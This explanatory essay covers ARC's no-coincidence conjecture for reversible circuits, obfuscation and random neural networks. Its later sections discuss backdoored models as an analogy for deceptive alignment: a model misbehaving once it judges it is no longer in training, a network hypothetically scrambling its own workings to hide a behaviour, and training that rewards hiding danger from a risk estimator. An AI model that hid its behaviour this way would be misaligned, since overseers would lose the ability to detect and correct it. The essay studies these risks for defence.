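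The first version for circuits used ordinary circuits that read n bits and return a single bit. The coincidence was that the circuit returned 1 on every input. ARC found two faults:

- **Random circuits are often constant.** In some of the most natural distributions, including deep layered circuits, most circuits return the same bit on every input. Always returning 1 is then no surprise.
- **Sampling is enough.** Even with a better distribution, V could run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if it always saw 1. A circuit that returns 1 half the time would pass 20 such tests only about once in a million tries. V would need no explanation, so the conjecture would be true without telling us anything about explanations.

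ARC then considered circuits that read 2n bits and return n bits, and took the coincidence to be that no input gives all zeros. This fixes the second fault, because a random function would return all zeros on only one input in 2ⁿ, too few for V to find by sampling. But ordinary random circuits still tend to lose information from layer to layer. Reversible circuits don't lose information, because different inputs always give different outputs.

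ARC does not insist on the final wording and would want to revise the conjecture again if someone found a clever way for V to succeed by sampling.

### Why 99% and not 100%

If the second condition were stricter and required V to reject every circuit without property P, whatever the explanation, then a circuit would have an acceptable explanation exactly when it had P. Such an explanation would be a certificate in the sense of NP.

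ARC argues that deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP. If every circuit with property P had a short certificate, so would every "yes" answer to a problem in coNP, and NP would equal coNP. The converse also holds. A hit is a short certificate that a circuit lacks property P, so the problem is in coNP. If NP = coNP, circuits with the property also have short certificates, which V can check. The 100% version is therefore equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists expect to be false.

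To show that the problem is coNP-hard, ARC starts with an ordinary circuit C that reads n bits and returns one bit. C is satisfiable if some input makes it return 1. ARC then defines a reversible circuit C′ on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z:

- If C(x) = 1, C′ returns (x, y, z) unchanged.
- If C(x) = 0, C′ returns x and y unchanged and flips every bit of z.

Applying C′ twice gives back the original input, so C′ is one to one. When z is all zeros, the input ends in n zeros. If C(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros, which is a hit. If C(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones, which is not a hit.

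So C′ has a hit exactly when C is satisfiable, and it has property P exactly when C is unsatisfiable. ARC mistakenly writes "satisfiable" in its footnote. ARC's argument needs the corrected version, because deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is coNP-hard. The footnote's version would instead show that deciding whether a circuit has property P is NP-hard.

This reduction does not rule out the 99% version, because V can accept any circuit that shows signs of unusual structure. For n = 20, a circuit in ARC's distribution has 8,000 gates, each one of 40,320 possible kinds, so a random circuit will rarely use the same kind more than a few times. If a circuit uses one kind 500 times, V can accept it without working out whether it has property P. Likewise, V could accept every circuit built the same way as C′, whether or not C is satisfiable, because such circuits almost never arise at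 random.

V can wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. As Dunbar and Aaronson note, far fewer than 1% have property P, which leaves room for false positives. Because so few circuits have P, it makes almost no difference whether the 99% refers to all random circuits or only to those without P. Whether a verifier could reject a much larger share than 99% is a separate question.

### Why V must accept some circuits without property P

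A circuit could leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n bits with no discernible structure. Only those 2n bits affect whether an input is a hit. If the last n of them are zeros, the other n can take 2ⁿ values, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving a hit. On average, one of these values gives a hit, so the probability that none does is about 1/e, or 37%.

About 37% of these circuits therefore have property P, and V must accept all of that 37%. But the only notable feature they share seems to be that they leave the first n bits unchanged, which is equally true of the other 63%. To separate the two groups, V would need a short certificate that a random-looking scramble has no hits, and there is no reason to expect one when the absence of hits is due to chance. So V should accept every circuit with this structure, including the 63% that lack property P. This barely affects whether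 V meets the second condition, because a random circuit almost never leaves its first n bits unchanged.

An explanation that V accepts is therefore a kind of heuristic argument. Pointing out that the first n bits stay fixed raises the estimated probability of P from e^(−2ⁿ) to 37%, which is enough for V to accept but far short of a proof. ARC hopes finding a suitable V would be a step towards formalising heuristic arguments in general.

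V might use π in a way that would not ordinarily count as an explanation, because the conjecture does not require π to describe structure. ARC admits this, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons.

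## What would it take to refute the conjecture?

The conjecture is that at least one efficient verifier V works, so refuting it requires showing that every efficient verifier fails. A verifier fails if it rejects some circuit with property P whatever explanation it is given, or if it accepts more than 1% of random circuits. The rejected circuit can be different for each verifier.

### A refutation would prove NP ≠ coNP

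If NP = coNP, the conjecture would be true. An efficient verifier could then accept exactly the circuits with property P, as the 100% version of the conjecture requires. That verifier would also meet the 99% condition, because far fewer than 1% of random circuits have the property.

Disproving the conjecture would also prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP, which theorists have been trying to prove since the 1970s. Glauber De Bona points this out in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* and concludes that disproving the conjecture should be rather hard.

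This reasoning assumes that property P is rare. If more than 1% of circuits had it, no verifier could accept all of those and still reject 99% of random circuits, so the conjecture as ARC words it would be false for a reason unrelated to NP. This happens at n = 1, where the circuit is a single gate and one gate in 70 has property P, so the conjecture is best read as a claim about large n. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, writes that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if property P turned out to be common at large n too. De Bona avoids the issue with a slightly weaker version, in which V must reject 99% of the random circuits that *lack* property P.

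The difficulty of refuting the conjecture is not evidence that it is true. Hilton says that ARC also expects NP ≠ coNP. His colleague Eric Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, though he mentions discussing it with only a few professors.

### Why it is not enough to exhibit circuits

A commenter on ARC's post noticed a problem with the natural way to refute the conjecture, which is to construct a family of circuits that have property P but no short explanations. Anyone who presents such a family has to prove that its members have property P, and V can accept that proof as the explanation. V only needs a built-in proof checker, a general proof that covers the family, and a quick way to confirm that C belongs to it. If the proof system is sound, this never leads V to accept a circuit that lacks property P.

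Neyman replied that this rules out only constructive refutations. Someone might prove that every V misses some circuit with property P, but not be able to identify the circuit. For example, "the first circuit with property P that V rejects" describes exactly one circuit if any such circuit exists, but confirming that a given circuit fits the description could take exponential time.

Generating the circuits at random does not help refute the conjecture. Suppose an efficient sampler turns a string of random bits, called its seed, into a circuit, and every circuit it produces has property P. V can treat π as a seed, run the sampler on it, and accept if the result is C. Every circuit the sampler can produce then has an explanation that V accepts, and V accepts no circuit that lacks P. This works even if nobody could recover the seed from the circuit, because the conjecture does not require explanations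 to be easy to find. The same reasoning applies to circuits that an efficient program has obfuscated, meaning rewritten to hide how they work.

A single V can include many samplers if they all finish within one polynomial time limit, but not an endless series of samplers in which each takes longer than the last. If V runs in time |C|³, where |C| is the size of the circuit, a refuter could use a sampler that needs |C|⁴ steps. A slower V could include that sampler, but the refuter could then use one that needs |C|⁵. Such a series could refute the conjecture if someone had a recipe for all of its samplers and a proof that each one defeats every faster verifier.

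### Circuits that no short program can print

A counting argument that is not in ARC's post further restricts the possible counterexamples. ARC's random circuits come from a list of N equally likely possibilities, so a circuit can be identified by its position in the list, which takes log₂N bits. We can call this position the circuit's uniform code. For n = 10, it is about 21,306 bits long.

Now let V treat π as a computer program. V accepts C if the program is at least 8 bits shorter than the uniform code and prints C within a fixed polynomial time, such as |C|³ steps. For n = 10, the program can have at most 21,298 bits. There are about 2²¹³⁰⁶ circuits but fewer than 2²¹²⁹⁹ programs that short, and each program prints at most one circuit. So fewer than one circuit in 128 has a program that V accepts. The same calculation works for every n.

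This V always meets the second condition, so if the conjecture is false, V must fail the first, which means there are circuits with property P that no such program prints. The argument also holds for |C|¹⁰ or any other polynomial limit. V can also immediately accept any circuit with a different layout from ARC's random circuits, such as a different number of layers, without affecting the 99% condition. A refutation therefore needs circuits that have property P, have the same layout as ARC's random circuits, and cannot be compressed by even 8 bits, whatever polynomial time limit V uses.

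The simplest circuits with property P, in which every gate on the last wire either always flips that wire's bit or never does, are far more compressible than this. Only one gate in 35 is of this kind, so specifying each one takes about 5.1 fewer bits. The total saving is about 513 bits for a circuit with n = 10, which has 100 layers, and about 2,050 bits for one with n = 20, which has 400. The decoding instructions use up some of this saving, but their length hardly grows with n.

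If running time did not matter, every large circuit with property P would have a short program. The program could go through all N circuits, test each on every relevant input, and print the i-th circuit that passes. If at most one circuit in 2ⁿ has property P, writing down i takes at least n fewer bits than the uniform code uses. But for n = 10 this search could take more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ steps. A refuter therefore needs circuits that only a slow program can compress.

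ARC has suggested that structure always allows fast compression. *Competing with sampling* considers programs whose structure would cause an estimator to misjudge their average output. ARC's intuition is that someone who understood this structure could write the program more compactly, in a form that unpacks quickly. ARC has not proved this, but offers it as a possible route to the matching sampling principle.

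If the same intuition holds for every large circuit with property P, then the compression verifier satisfies the conjecture. It would even satisfy a stronger version that ARC thinks is probably true, in which the explanation can be only slightly longer than the circuit. But this verifier never checks anything related to P. It would accept any compressible circuit, including those with many hits, so the conjecture would be true for what ARC calls an unsatisfying reason.

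### What a conditional refutation could rest on

Because an unconditional refutation is so hard, a refuter might instead start from an unproven hardness assumption. NP ≠ coNP does not seem to be enough. It implies that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificates, but turning those formulas into circuits with the previous section's construction C′ does not defeat V, because V can accept every circuit of that form.

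Other constructions face a similar obstacle. Suppose an efficient procedure turns unsatisfiable formulas into circuits with property P and satisfiable formulas into circuits without it. V can take the formula as the explanation and accept if the procedure turns it into C. This V fails the 99% condition only if the procedure can produce more than 1% of all random circuits. A refutation of this kind would therefore need a procedure that can produce that large a share of circuits but still maps every unsatisfiable formula to one of the rare circuits with property P.

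NP ≠ coNP would be enough to refute the conjecture for some contrived distributions of circuits. One commenter suggested that in some distributions, probably exactly 1% of circuits have property P. V would then have to accept that 1% and nothing else, which is as hard as the 100% version of the conjecture. ARC replied that it cares only about natural distributions, in which it expects the property to be exceptionally rare. Another commenter pointed out that some distributions make the conjecture trivially true, such as circuits made only of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit when two others are both 1, so these circuits send all zeros to all zeros and never have property P.

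A stronger assumption might concern nondeterministic tests, which accept a string if it has a suitable short certificate. In 1997, Steven Rudich defined two kinds of pseudorandom generator that are secure against such tests. Each stretches a short random seed into a longer string:

- A generator produces **super-bits** if no efficient nondeterministic test accepts random strings noticeably more often than it accepts the generator's outputs.
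- A generator produces **demi-bits** if no such test accepts a noticeable share of random strings while rejecting every output of the generator.

Researchers are still developing this theory. In *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness*, Tzameret and Zhang (2023) showed that demi-bits generators can be stretched to give longer outputs, a question open since Rudich's paper. *Hardness of Range Avoidance* (2025) describes demi-bits as the weaker of the two notions and discusses candidate constructions.

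Neither notion gives a refutation, because both concern certificates that a string is random, whereas V needs certificates that a circuit is *not* random. With an efficient generator, certificates of non-randomness are easy to provide, because the seed is one. A related conjecture by Rudich has the same asymmetry. *The Oracle Derandomization Hypothesis is False (And More) Assuming No Natural Proofs* (2025) explains that the conjecture is roughly that it is hard to certify that a random truth table, which lists a function's output on every input, has no small circuit. Certifying that a truth table *does* have a small circuit is easy, because the circuit is the certificate.

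Demi-bits require the generator's outputs to include a member of every NP set that contains a noticeable share of random strings. A refutation instead requires the circuits with property P to include a member of every *coNP* set that contains at least 99% of random circuits. No single efficient generator can produce a member of every such set, because the circuits it cannot produce form a coNP set, which contains nearly all random circuits if the seeds are short. A suitable assumption would have to be about circuits that no efficient process generates, or about an infinite series of ever slower samplers. It would also have to ensure that the circuits have property P, which Rudich's generators are not designed to do.

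### De Bona's amplification argument

The conjecture would be easier to attack if V had to reject more than 99% of random circuits. Neyman suspects that V could reject all but an exponentially small share. He calls 99% a "kind-of lazy" choice that avoids specifying how V's running time or the length of π depends on the error rate. The compression verifier is consistent with this, because if it required a saving of 21 bits instead of 8, it would accept fewer than one in a million random circuits.

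De Bona's post describes a way to make any successful verifier more accurate, under an extra assumption. Suppose a verifier V meets his weaker version of the conjecture, and call a circuit a *false positive* if V accepts it although it lacks property P. Every false positive has a short certificate, made up of a hit and an explanation that V accepts, so recognising false positives is a problem in NP. Deciding whether a circuit has a hit is NP-complete, so any problem in NP can be translated into it. There is therefore an efficient procedure f that turns each circuit C into a circuit f(C) that has a hit exactly when C is a false positive.

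De Bona's improved verifier requires explanations for both C and f(C), and accepts C only if V accepts both circuits.

- If C has property P, it is not a false positive, so f(C) also has property P and V accepts both.
- If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks property P, so the improved verifier rejects C unless V also makes a mistake on f(C).

The improved verifier never makes more mistakes than V, but it makes fewer only if V sometimes gets f(C) right. De Bona therefore assumes *Reduction-Regularity*: roughly, that there is always a suitable f for which at least a fixed fraction δ of the translated circuits with hits are not themselves false positives. Each round then multiplies the error rate by at most 1 − δ, so m rounds reduce it from 1% to at most 1% × (1 − δ)ᵐ. If δ = 0.1, for example, 22 rounds bring it below 0.1%.

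If each translation takes |C|² steps, every round doubles the exponent in the bound on V's running time, so after 22 rounds the exponent is about four million times larger. V still runs in polynomial time, but it would be too slow to use.

De Bona finds Reduction-Regularity "quite reasonable", but he gives a reason to doubt it. The false positives all have some structure that V wrongly treats as a sign of property P, and f might carry that structure over to f(C). He suggests that translating the problem into logical formulas and back would probably remove that structure. If Reduction-Regularity holds, the original conjecture is easier to refute, because it would be enough to prove that every V wrongly accepts at least one in a million of the circuits that lack property P.

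De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false, although his argument does not show this. Hilton replied that he saw no reason why Reduction-Regularity should hold. He also found the amplified version plausible, so a proof that the original implies it would not make him much less confident in the original.

In the same discussion, De Bona said that stronger assumptions might make V's running time grow only in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the error rate. Neyman pointed out that this would eliminate errors. For n = 10, an error rate below 2⁻²¹³⁰⁷ would mean fewer than one false positive among all the circuits, and therefore none. Since log₂(1/ε) would be only about 21,307, V would still be efficient. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, and Neyman thinks it unlikely that anyone could show this so easily. De Bona agreed that one of the assumptions, a shared time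 limit for all the translations, was optimistic.

### Are some things true for no reason?

Another commenter on ARC's post doubted the no-coincidence principle itself, citing two mathematical facts. The first is that some patterns hold for a very long time before breaking. For example, a standard formula overestimates the number of primes up to x for every x that anyone has checked, but it must eventually underestimate it. The second is Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some provable statements have only astronomically long proofs in a given formal system, although a stronger system proves them quickly. If the two occurred together, a striking pattern would have no reasonably short explanation, and the commenter thought it would be an enormous coincidence if that never happened.

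Hilton answered that a reason does not have to be a proof, and that V does not have to treat π as a proof. The commenter replied that any formal system of heuristic arguments would have its own blind spots, and appealed to Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*, that often the only way to find out what a simple system will do is to run it. On this view, most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than "we checked it and its true".

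ARC replies that it expects a reason for a true statement only when luck should not produce even one true statement among all those of the same length, as with property P at large n. There are 1,024 possible 10-bit statements, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and ARC does not claim that these have reasons.

The objection from Gödel's theorem is weaker for circuits than for mathematics in general. If a circuit has property P, running it on all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs proves this, so it has a proof of at most exponential length. The claim that some circuits with property P have no short proof in any system is equivalent to NP ≠ coNP, which ARC already expects.

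The compression verifier V also accepts the obvious candidates for irreducible behaviour. Consider a circuit that checks whether its input is a proof of a contradiction from the standard axioms of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, the circuit is unsatisfiable, and the construction C′ turns it into a circuit with property P. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms cannot prove their own consistency. But a short program prints the resulting circuit, so V accepts it. The same is true of any large circuit that runs a simple rule for many steps. Irreducibility could therefore refute the conjecture only through circuits that are too complicated for a short program to print quickly. Irreducibility remains a serious objection to Gowers's informal principle, because V would accept the simple circuits without any reason why they have property P.

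### ARC's experiments with small circuits

A third commenter asked why a random circuit with n layers and property P should have a short heuristic argument. Neyman replied that ARC had tried this with small reversible circuits and found the reason immediately obvious from looking at each circuit. His comment does not give the circuits' sizes or how many ARC examined. He acknowledged that larger circuits might be different, and said ARC's confidence about them comes mostly from the same intuition as Gowers's.

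A rough calculation suggests that this result is unsurprising. With n = 4 and four layers, about one circuit in nine million would have property P by chance if the circuits behaved like random permutations. About one in 750,000 has it because one of the last four wires always flips its bit in the simple way described above. Even in such a small circuit, this one kind of structure produces property P about 12 times as often as chance would. A random sample of circuits with property P will mostly contain the most common kinds of structure, which are probably also the easiest to see. But V has to accept *every* circuit with property P, and a counterexample could be so rare that sampling would almost never find it.

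## Does program obfuscation make networks impossible to explain?

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but hides how it does so. Programmers have used informal versions for decades to discourage copying, and people have always managed to undo them. Cryptographers now have a version with a security proof that rests on well-studied assumptions. ARC hopes to explain every network from its structure, and obfuscation could hide the structure of any program. An explanation can still exist even if nobody can find it, and ARC's conjectures differ in whether they require that an explanation can be found or only that it exists.

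### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Goldreich, Impagliazzo and colleagues informally describe an obfuscator as an efficient, probabilistic "compiler". It takes a program, makes random choices and outputs a new program that computes the same function. Ideally, someone with the new program's code would learn no more from it than from running it. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explain in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* that this is impossible in general, because even perfectly scrambled code can be more useful than the ability to run it.

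Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a weaker goal. It requires that, for any two circuits of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient algorithm given an obfuscated version of one can tell which circuit it came from noticeably more often than by guessing. For example, x1 AND (x2 OR x3) computes the same function as (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3). Once the first circuit has an extra gate that does nothing, the two are the same size, and iO hides which one the programmer wrote.

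Researchers broke many of the early constructions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that iO exists for all circuits of polynomial size if four assumptions hold:

- **SXDH.** In certain algebraic groups, an efficient algorithm that sees g, gᵃ and gᵇ cannot tell gᵃᵇ from a random element.
- **Learning with errors.** Random linear equations that hide a secret look like noise if each one contains a small error.
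- **Learning parity with noise.** The same is true if most of the equations are exact but a small fraction are wrong by a random amount.
- **A very simple pseudorandom generator.** Some generator stretches n random bits to n^(1+τ) random-looking bits, for some τ above 0, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

All four must hold even against some algorithms that take longer than polynomial time. Canetti and colleagues say the resulting programs are far too large and slow for practical use.

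### Scrambling a reversible circuit

Canetti and colleagues propose a different obfuscator that works on reversible circuits, the same objects as in the no-coincidence conjecture. It repeats two steps many times:

1. Pick a small group of gates in the circuit.
2. Replace it with a randomly chosen group that computes the same permutation.

The simplest version, which rewrites neighbouring gates, is easy to undo. In a circuit with 100 wires, about 96% of pairs of gates can trade places without changing the result, so the rewriting mostly reorders them. Sorting the gates into a standard order reverses this.

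The proposal has two stages. An "inflationary" stage replaces small groups of gates with slightly larger ones, adding redundancy. A "kneading" stage then replaces larger groups with others of equal size, which is meant to spread the redundancy through the circuit until nobody can efficiently locate and remove it. To obfuscate a long circuit, the method scrambles each gate separately, joins the pieces and scrambles the joins again.

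The security argument relies on a new assumption about random circuits that compute the same function. It builds on Gowers's conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom, which is much like the one ARC cites. Canetti and colleagues warn that their assumption might be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false, because nobody knows how to sample the circuits it describes. They call their analysis of the rewriting process "far from rigorous".

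### Existing and being findable

Suppose we start with a circuit C₀ that has property P because its last bit always flips, and scramble it into a circuit C by local rewriting. C computes the same permutation on the same wires, so it also has property P, although the reason may no longer be visible.

C still has an explanation, namely C₀ and the list of rewrites. The verifier V confirms that C₀ flips its last bit, then replays the rewrites. Each rewrite involves only a few wires, so V can check it by trying every setting of those wires. V accepts if the final circuit is C. Obfuscating a circuit with evident structure therefore does not refute the no-coincidence conjecture, because the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices serve as the explanation, as with efficient samplers in general.

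It leaves some doubt about the stronger version, in which the explanation can be at most slightly longer than the circuit, because the list of rewrites could be much longer.

Canetti and colleagues point out that short lists of rewrites probably do not connect *every* pair of circuits with the same size and function. If they did, each list would be a short proof that two circuits are equivalent, and NP would equal coNP. But an obfuscated circuit always has such a list connecting it to the original, because the obfuscator made it by applying those rewrites.

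Finding an explanation from C alone is a different problem. Suppose that for every circuit with property P, an efficient algorithm F could find an explanation that V accepts. Running F and then V would give an efficient test that accepts every circuit with property P and rejects at least 99% of random circuits. So F cannot exist if some efficient process produces circuits with property P that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones.

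Scrambling C₀ would not be enough, because anyone who ran it a few times would see that the last bit always flips. The starting circuits would need outputs that look random too. Ordinary iO also does not guarantee random-looking code. If the obfuscated code had a recognisable format, F could point to the format and V could accept every circuit that had it.

But iO does defeat any efficient method that tries to recover the original mechanism from the finished code. If two programs compute the same function by different mechanisms, the method must give practically indistinguishable answers about their obfuscated versions. This is harmless because the two programs behave identically on every input. The important case for safety is two programs that differ on a rare input.

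### A game about backdoors

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger, and almost normally on everything else. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive models. Researchers have shown that, under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by efficiently inspecting the model without a particular input in mind. The paper therefore gives the defender a particular input and has them judge whether it is the trigger.

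Their game uses a class of functions that each read n bits and return one bit:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which. The defender sees the function's full description.

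The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would take two functions that differ on one input and use either as the original, so the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win reliably if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender learns a new function from a limited number of samples of the given function, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote on the suspicious input. The samples rarely include an input where f and f* differ, so the vote usually matches f. For example, if d = 1,000 and ε is one in a million, a defender who learns each new function from about 200,000 samples wins about 98.5% of the time.

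The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, but if an efficient algorithm can learn the class, an efficient defender can use that algorithm instead. Christiano and colleagues show that defence can take much less computation than learning. A decision tree answers by checking one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf. For uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to run the tree once and reject the input if the leaf is unusually deep.

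Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε = 2⁻⁶⁰. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, about one in a million. If x* reaches a leaf at depth a in f and at depth b in f*, the two trees differ on at least a fraction 2^(−a−b) of inputs, so a + b must be at least 60. The trigger was chosen without regard to f's leaves, so a is almost certainly below 30, which puts b above 30. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer.

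For larger classes, even a simple rewrite can defeat a mechanistic defence. Thomas Read found a pair of formulas on n input bits that differ only when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. Written the natural way, the backdoored formula contains a part that outputs 1 on about one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, which looks suspicious. In a rearranged version, every combination of inputs to every gate occurs at least an eighth of the time. For n = 100, the rearranged formula has 294 gates instead of 100.

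### What the defender cannot do

If iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers can use one to build a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key K. They can also "puncture" the key at an input x*, producing a new key that computes the function on every other input but reveals nothing about the output at x*.

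The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated circuit that contains the key K. The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated circuit that contains the punctured key and returns the wrong answer at x*. For n = 100, the two functions differ on one of about 10³⁰ inputs.

The proof introduces a third circuit that contains the punctured key but stores the correct answer at x*. It computes the same function as f, so iO makes its obfuscated version indistinguishable from f. It differs from f* only in the stored answer, and the punctured key doesn't reveal which answer is correct. So an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

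Any efficient method for examining a finished circuit and reliably detecting when an input triggers abnormal behaviour would win this game. Under the two assumptions, no such method works for every circuit, even though the attacker knows exactly why f* behaves as it does.

The analogy with deception is weaker for the positive results. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that a deceptive model's trigger would not be randomly chosen, because the model would misbehave when its reasoning suggested it was no longer in training. Relearning the function might also recreate the deception, since ordinary training produced it.

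### Can an explainer learn more by watching training?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that obfuscation would make finished weights hopeless to analyse in the worst case. It proposes watching training and recording the network's structure as it forms. This would work against the attacker in the game, because a defender who had seen K could compute the original answer for the suspicious input and compare it with the answer given. ARC suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's whole computation, but it has not proved a theorem about that version.

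ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argued earlier that finding explanations would take a manageable amount of computation. If an explanation were no larger than the model, an exhaustive search for it would take no longer than an exhaustive search for the model. Because training changes the model in small steps, each step should require only a small change to the explanation.

ARC noticed a problem with this argument in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a correlation between cells might require describing a pattern of 250 cells. ARC replies that the pattern matters only if it often appears by chance, in which case a search that takes about as much computation as running the grid should find it. ARC concedes that it has no strong argument that explanations are always this easy to find,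 and no convincing counterexample.

A complete record of training is also not a useful explanation by itself. AlphaZero, a system that learned board games without a training set, is determined by a short program and a random seed. Rerunning the program would reproduce its weights but would not show what it does in a rare position. The Alignment Research Center suggests supplementing the short program with longer, faster ones, but calls these ideas half-baked.

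**A network that hides its own workings.** Suppose a network learned a behaviour in a readable form, then influenced its own training so that the behaviour survived only in a scrambled form. Someone who had fully explained the network up to that point would already have the readable version. The scrambling computation, including any random choices it used, would also have passed through the network's activations. But someone who missed the scrambling routine might not understand what came afterwards.

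Structure that never has a readable form is harder to deal with. The attacker in the backdoor proof starts with K and hides it later, whereas gradient descent might build a behaviour through millions of small updates that are hard to interpret from the start. The watcher would see every random choice, such as the initial weights and data order, but might still not know what the updates had built. ARC's argument covers this case only if small changes to a network always have small explanations that take little compute to find, which ARC has not shown.

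ARC's reply does not help a developer who receives only the finished weights. Watching any further training would show the developer only what that training added. The supplier could provide an explanation, but might leave out inconvenient facts. The supplier could also provide the full training record, but checking it might mean repeating the training. Or the developer could train a new network to imitate the old one and watch that process, but the new network might be less capable or acquire the same fault.

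### Would ordinary training produce obfuscated structure?

Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as their construction, but that a trained model could plausibly be obfuscated in a looser sense. As evidence, ARC notes that most trained networks remain largely opaque to researchers.

People's inability to read a trained network is weak evidence that it is obfuscated in the cryptographic sense. A person can't read a decision tree with a million leaves either, but an algorithm can check the depth of a leaf almost instantly. ARC needs explanations that algorithms can use, so the relevant evidence would be a trained network whose structure neither people nor good algorithms can work out, and neither source reports one.

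There is some reason to expect heavy obfuscation to be rare. Gradient descent favours changes that improve a network's score, and scrambling a computation does not improve the score by itself. The known general-purpose obfuscation methods also add a great deal of computation, while a network has a fixed number of parameters. But Read's formula evades one natural test with only about three times as many gates, which is a reason not to rely too much on this expectation.

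The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to train models to lower an estimate of their catastrophe risk. If the estimator misses some kinds of dangerous structure, this training could favour those structures, because hiding the danger would lower the estimate as effectively as removing it. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate under this pressure, and thinks building one requires watching the training process. ARC says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning a model's structure into advice for an estimator, and it would regard continued failure to find one as "a huge red flag".

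## Does the conjecture carry over from circuits to neural networks?

ARC's conjecture is about reversible circuits, but ARC wants to explain trained neural networks, and nobody has shown that success with circuits would carry over. Someone could rewrite a trained network as a reversible circuit, but the result would look nothing like a random circuit. A verifier V could accept it for that reason alone, whatever the network did. One commenter on ARC's post advised ARC to show that its conjecture implies, or is equivalent to, the concrete result it wants. The alternative is to state a no-coincidence conjecture directly about networks. Dunbar and Aaronson have done this for one kind of random network, and the same commenter sketched a version for language models.

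### Why the conjecture needs a baseline

Whether a coincidence is surprising depends on what usually happens. Property P is surprising for reversible circuits because random circuits of this kind seem to behave like random permutations. A version of the conjecture for neural networks therefore needs random networks that behave like random functions, so that knowing a network's output on one input gives almost no information about its output on another.

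Many random networks don't behave this way. Each neuron in a network adds up the previous layer's values, each multiplied by a number called a weight, and applies a fixed "activation function" σ to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. In a deep enough ReLU network with random weights, all inputs of the same length give nearly the same output.

Suppose we call it a coincidence when no input makes all n of a network's outputs negative. If every input gave the same pattern of signs, that pattern would be all negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 20, about 999,999 in a million random networks would then have this property, so the property would need no explanation. ARC had the same problem with ordinary circuits.

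Dunbar and Aaronson, in a paper from October 2025 that they revised in January 2026, worked out which activation functions avoid this. Their theorem is about very wide networks with random, normally distributed weights, scaled so that the values keep the same variance from layer to layer. No input may be a multiple of another. As the network gets deeper, its outputs on different inputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and has mean zero under the standard normal distribution:

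E[σ(z)] = 0, where z has mean 0 and variance 1

Tanh qualifies because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU and GeLU qualify only after their means, about 0.40 and 0.28 respectively, are subtracted.

### How correlation passes from layer to layer

To see why the mean matters, consider the values z₁ and z₂ that one neuron computes from two different inputs, before applying σ. In a very wide network each value is a sum of many small random terms, so together they closely follow a joint normal distribution. Let both have variance 1, and let k be their correlation. The next layer adds up σ(z) over many neurons with fresh random weights, which gives a new correlation

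C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²]

We can simplify this by writing σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2, (z³ − 3z)/√6 and so on. If hᵢ is the polynomial of degree i, then

σ(z) = a₀ + a₁h₁(z) + a₂h₂(z) + …

A classical identity called Mehler's formula implies that E[hᵢ(z₁)hⱼ(z₂)] equals kⁱ when i = j and 0 otherwise. All the cross terms vanish, leaving

C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + a₂²k² + …) / (a₀² + a₁² + a₂² + …)

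So C is a polynomial in k, possibly with infinitely many terms. Its coefficients add up to 1, and none is negative because they come from squares.

The constant a₀ is the mean of σ. If it is zero, C(k) is a weighted average of k, k², k³ and higher powers. For k between 0 and 1, this average is smaller than k unless σ is linear, in which case all the weight is on k. So when σ is nonlinear, both positive and negative correlations move towards zero at every layer. If a₀ is not zero, C(0) is positive, so two uncorrelated values become correlated in the next layer.

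For ReLU, the formula works out as

C(k) = (√(1 − k²) + k(π − arccos k)) / π

Subtracting the mean from ReLU removes the constant term 1/π and divides the remaining terms by 1 − 1/π. The table below shows the results of these formulas, and of the corresponding series for tanh, for two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.50.

| Layers passed | ReLU | Shifted ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
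| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
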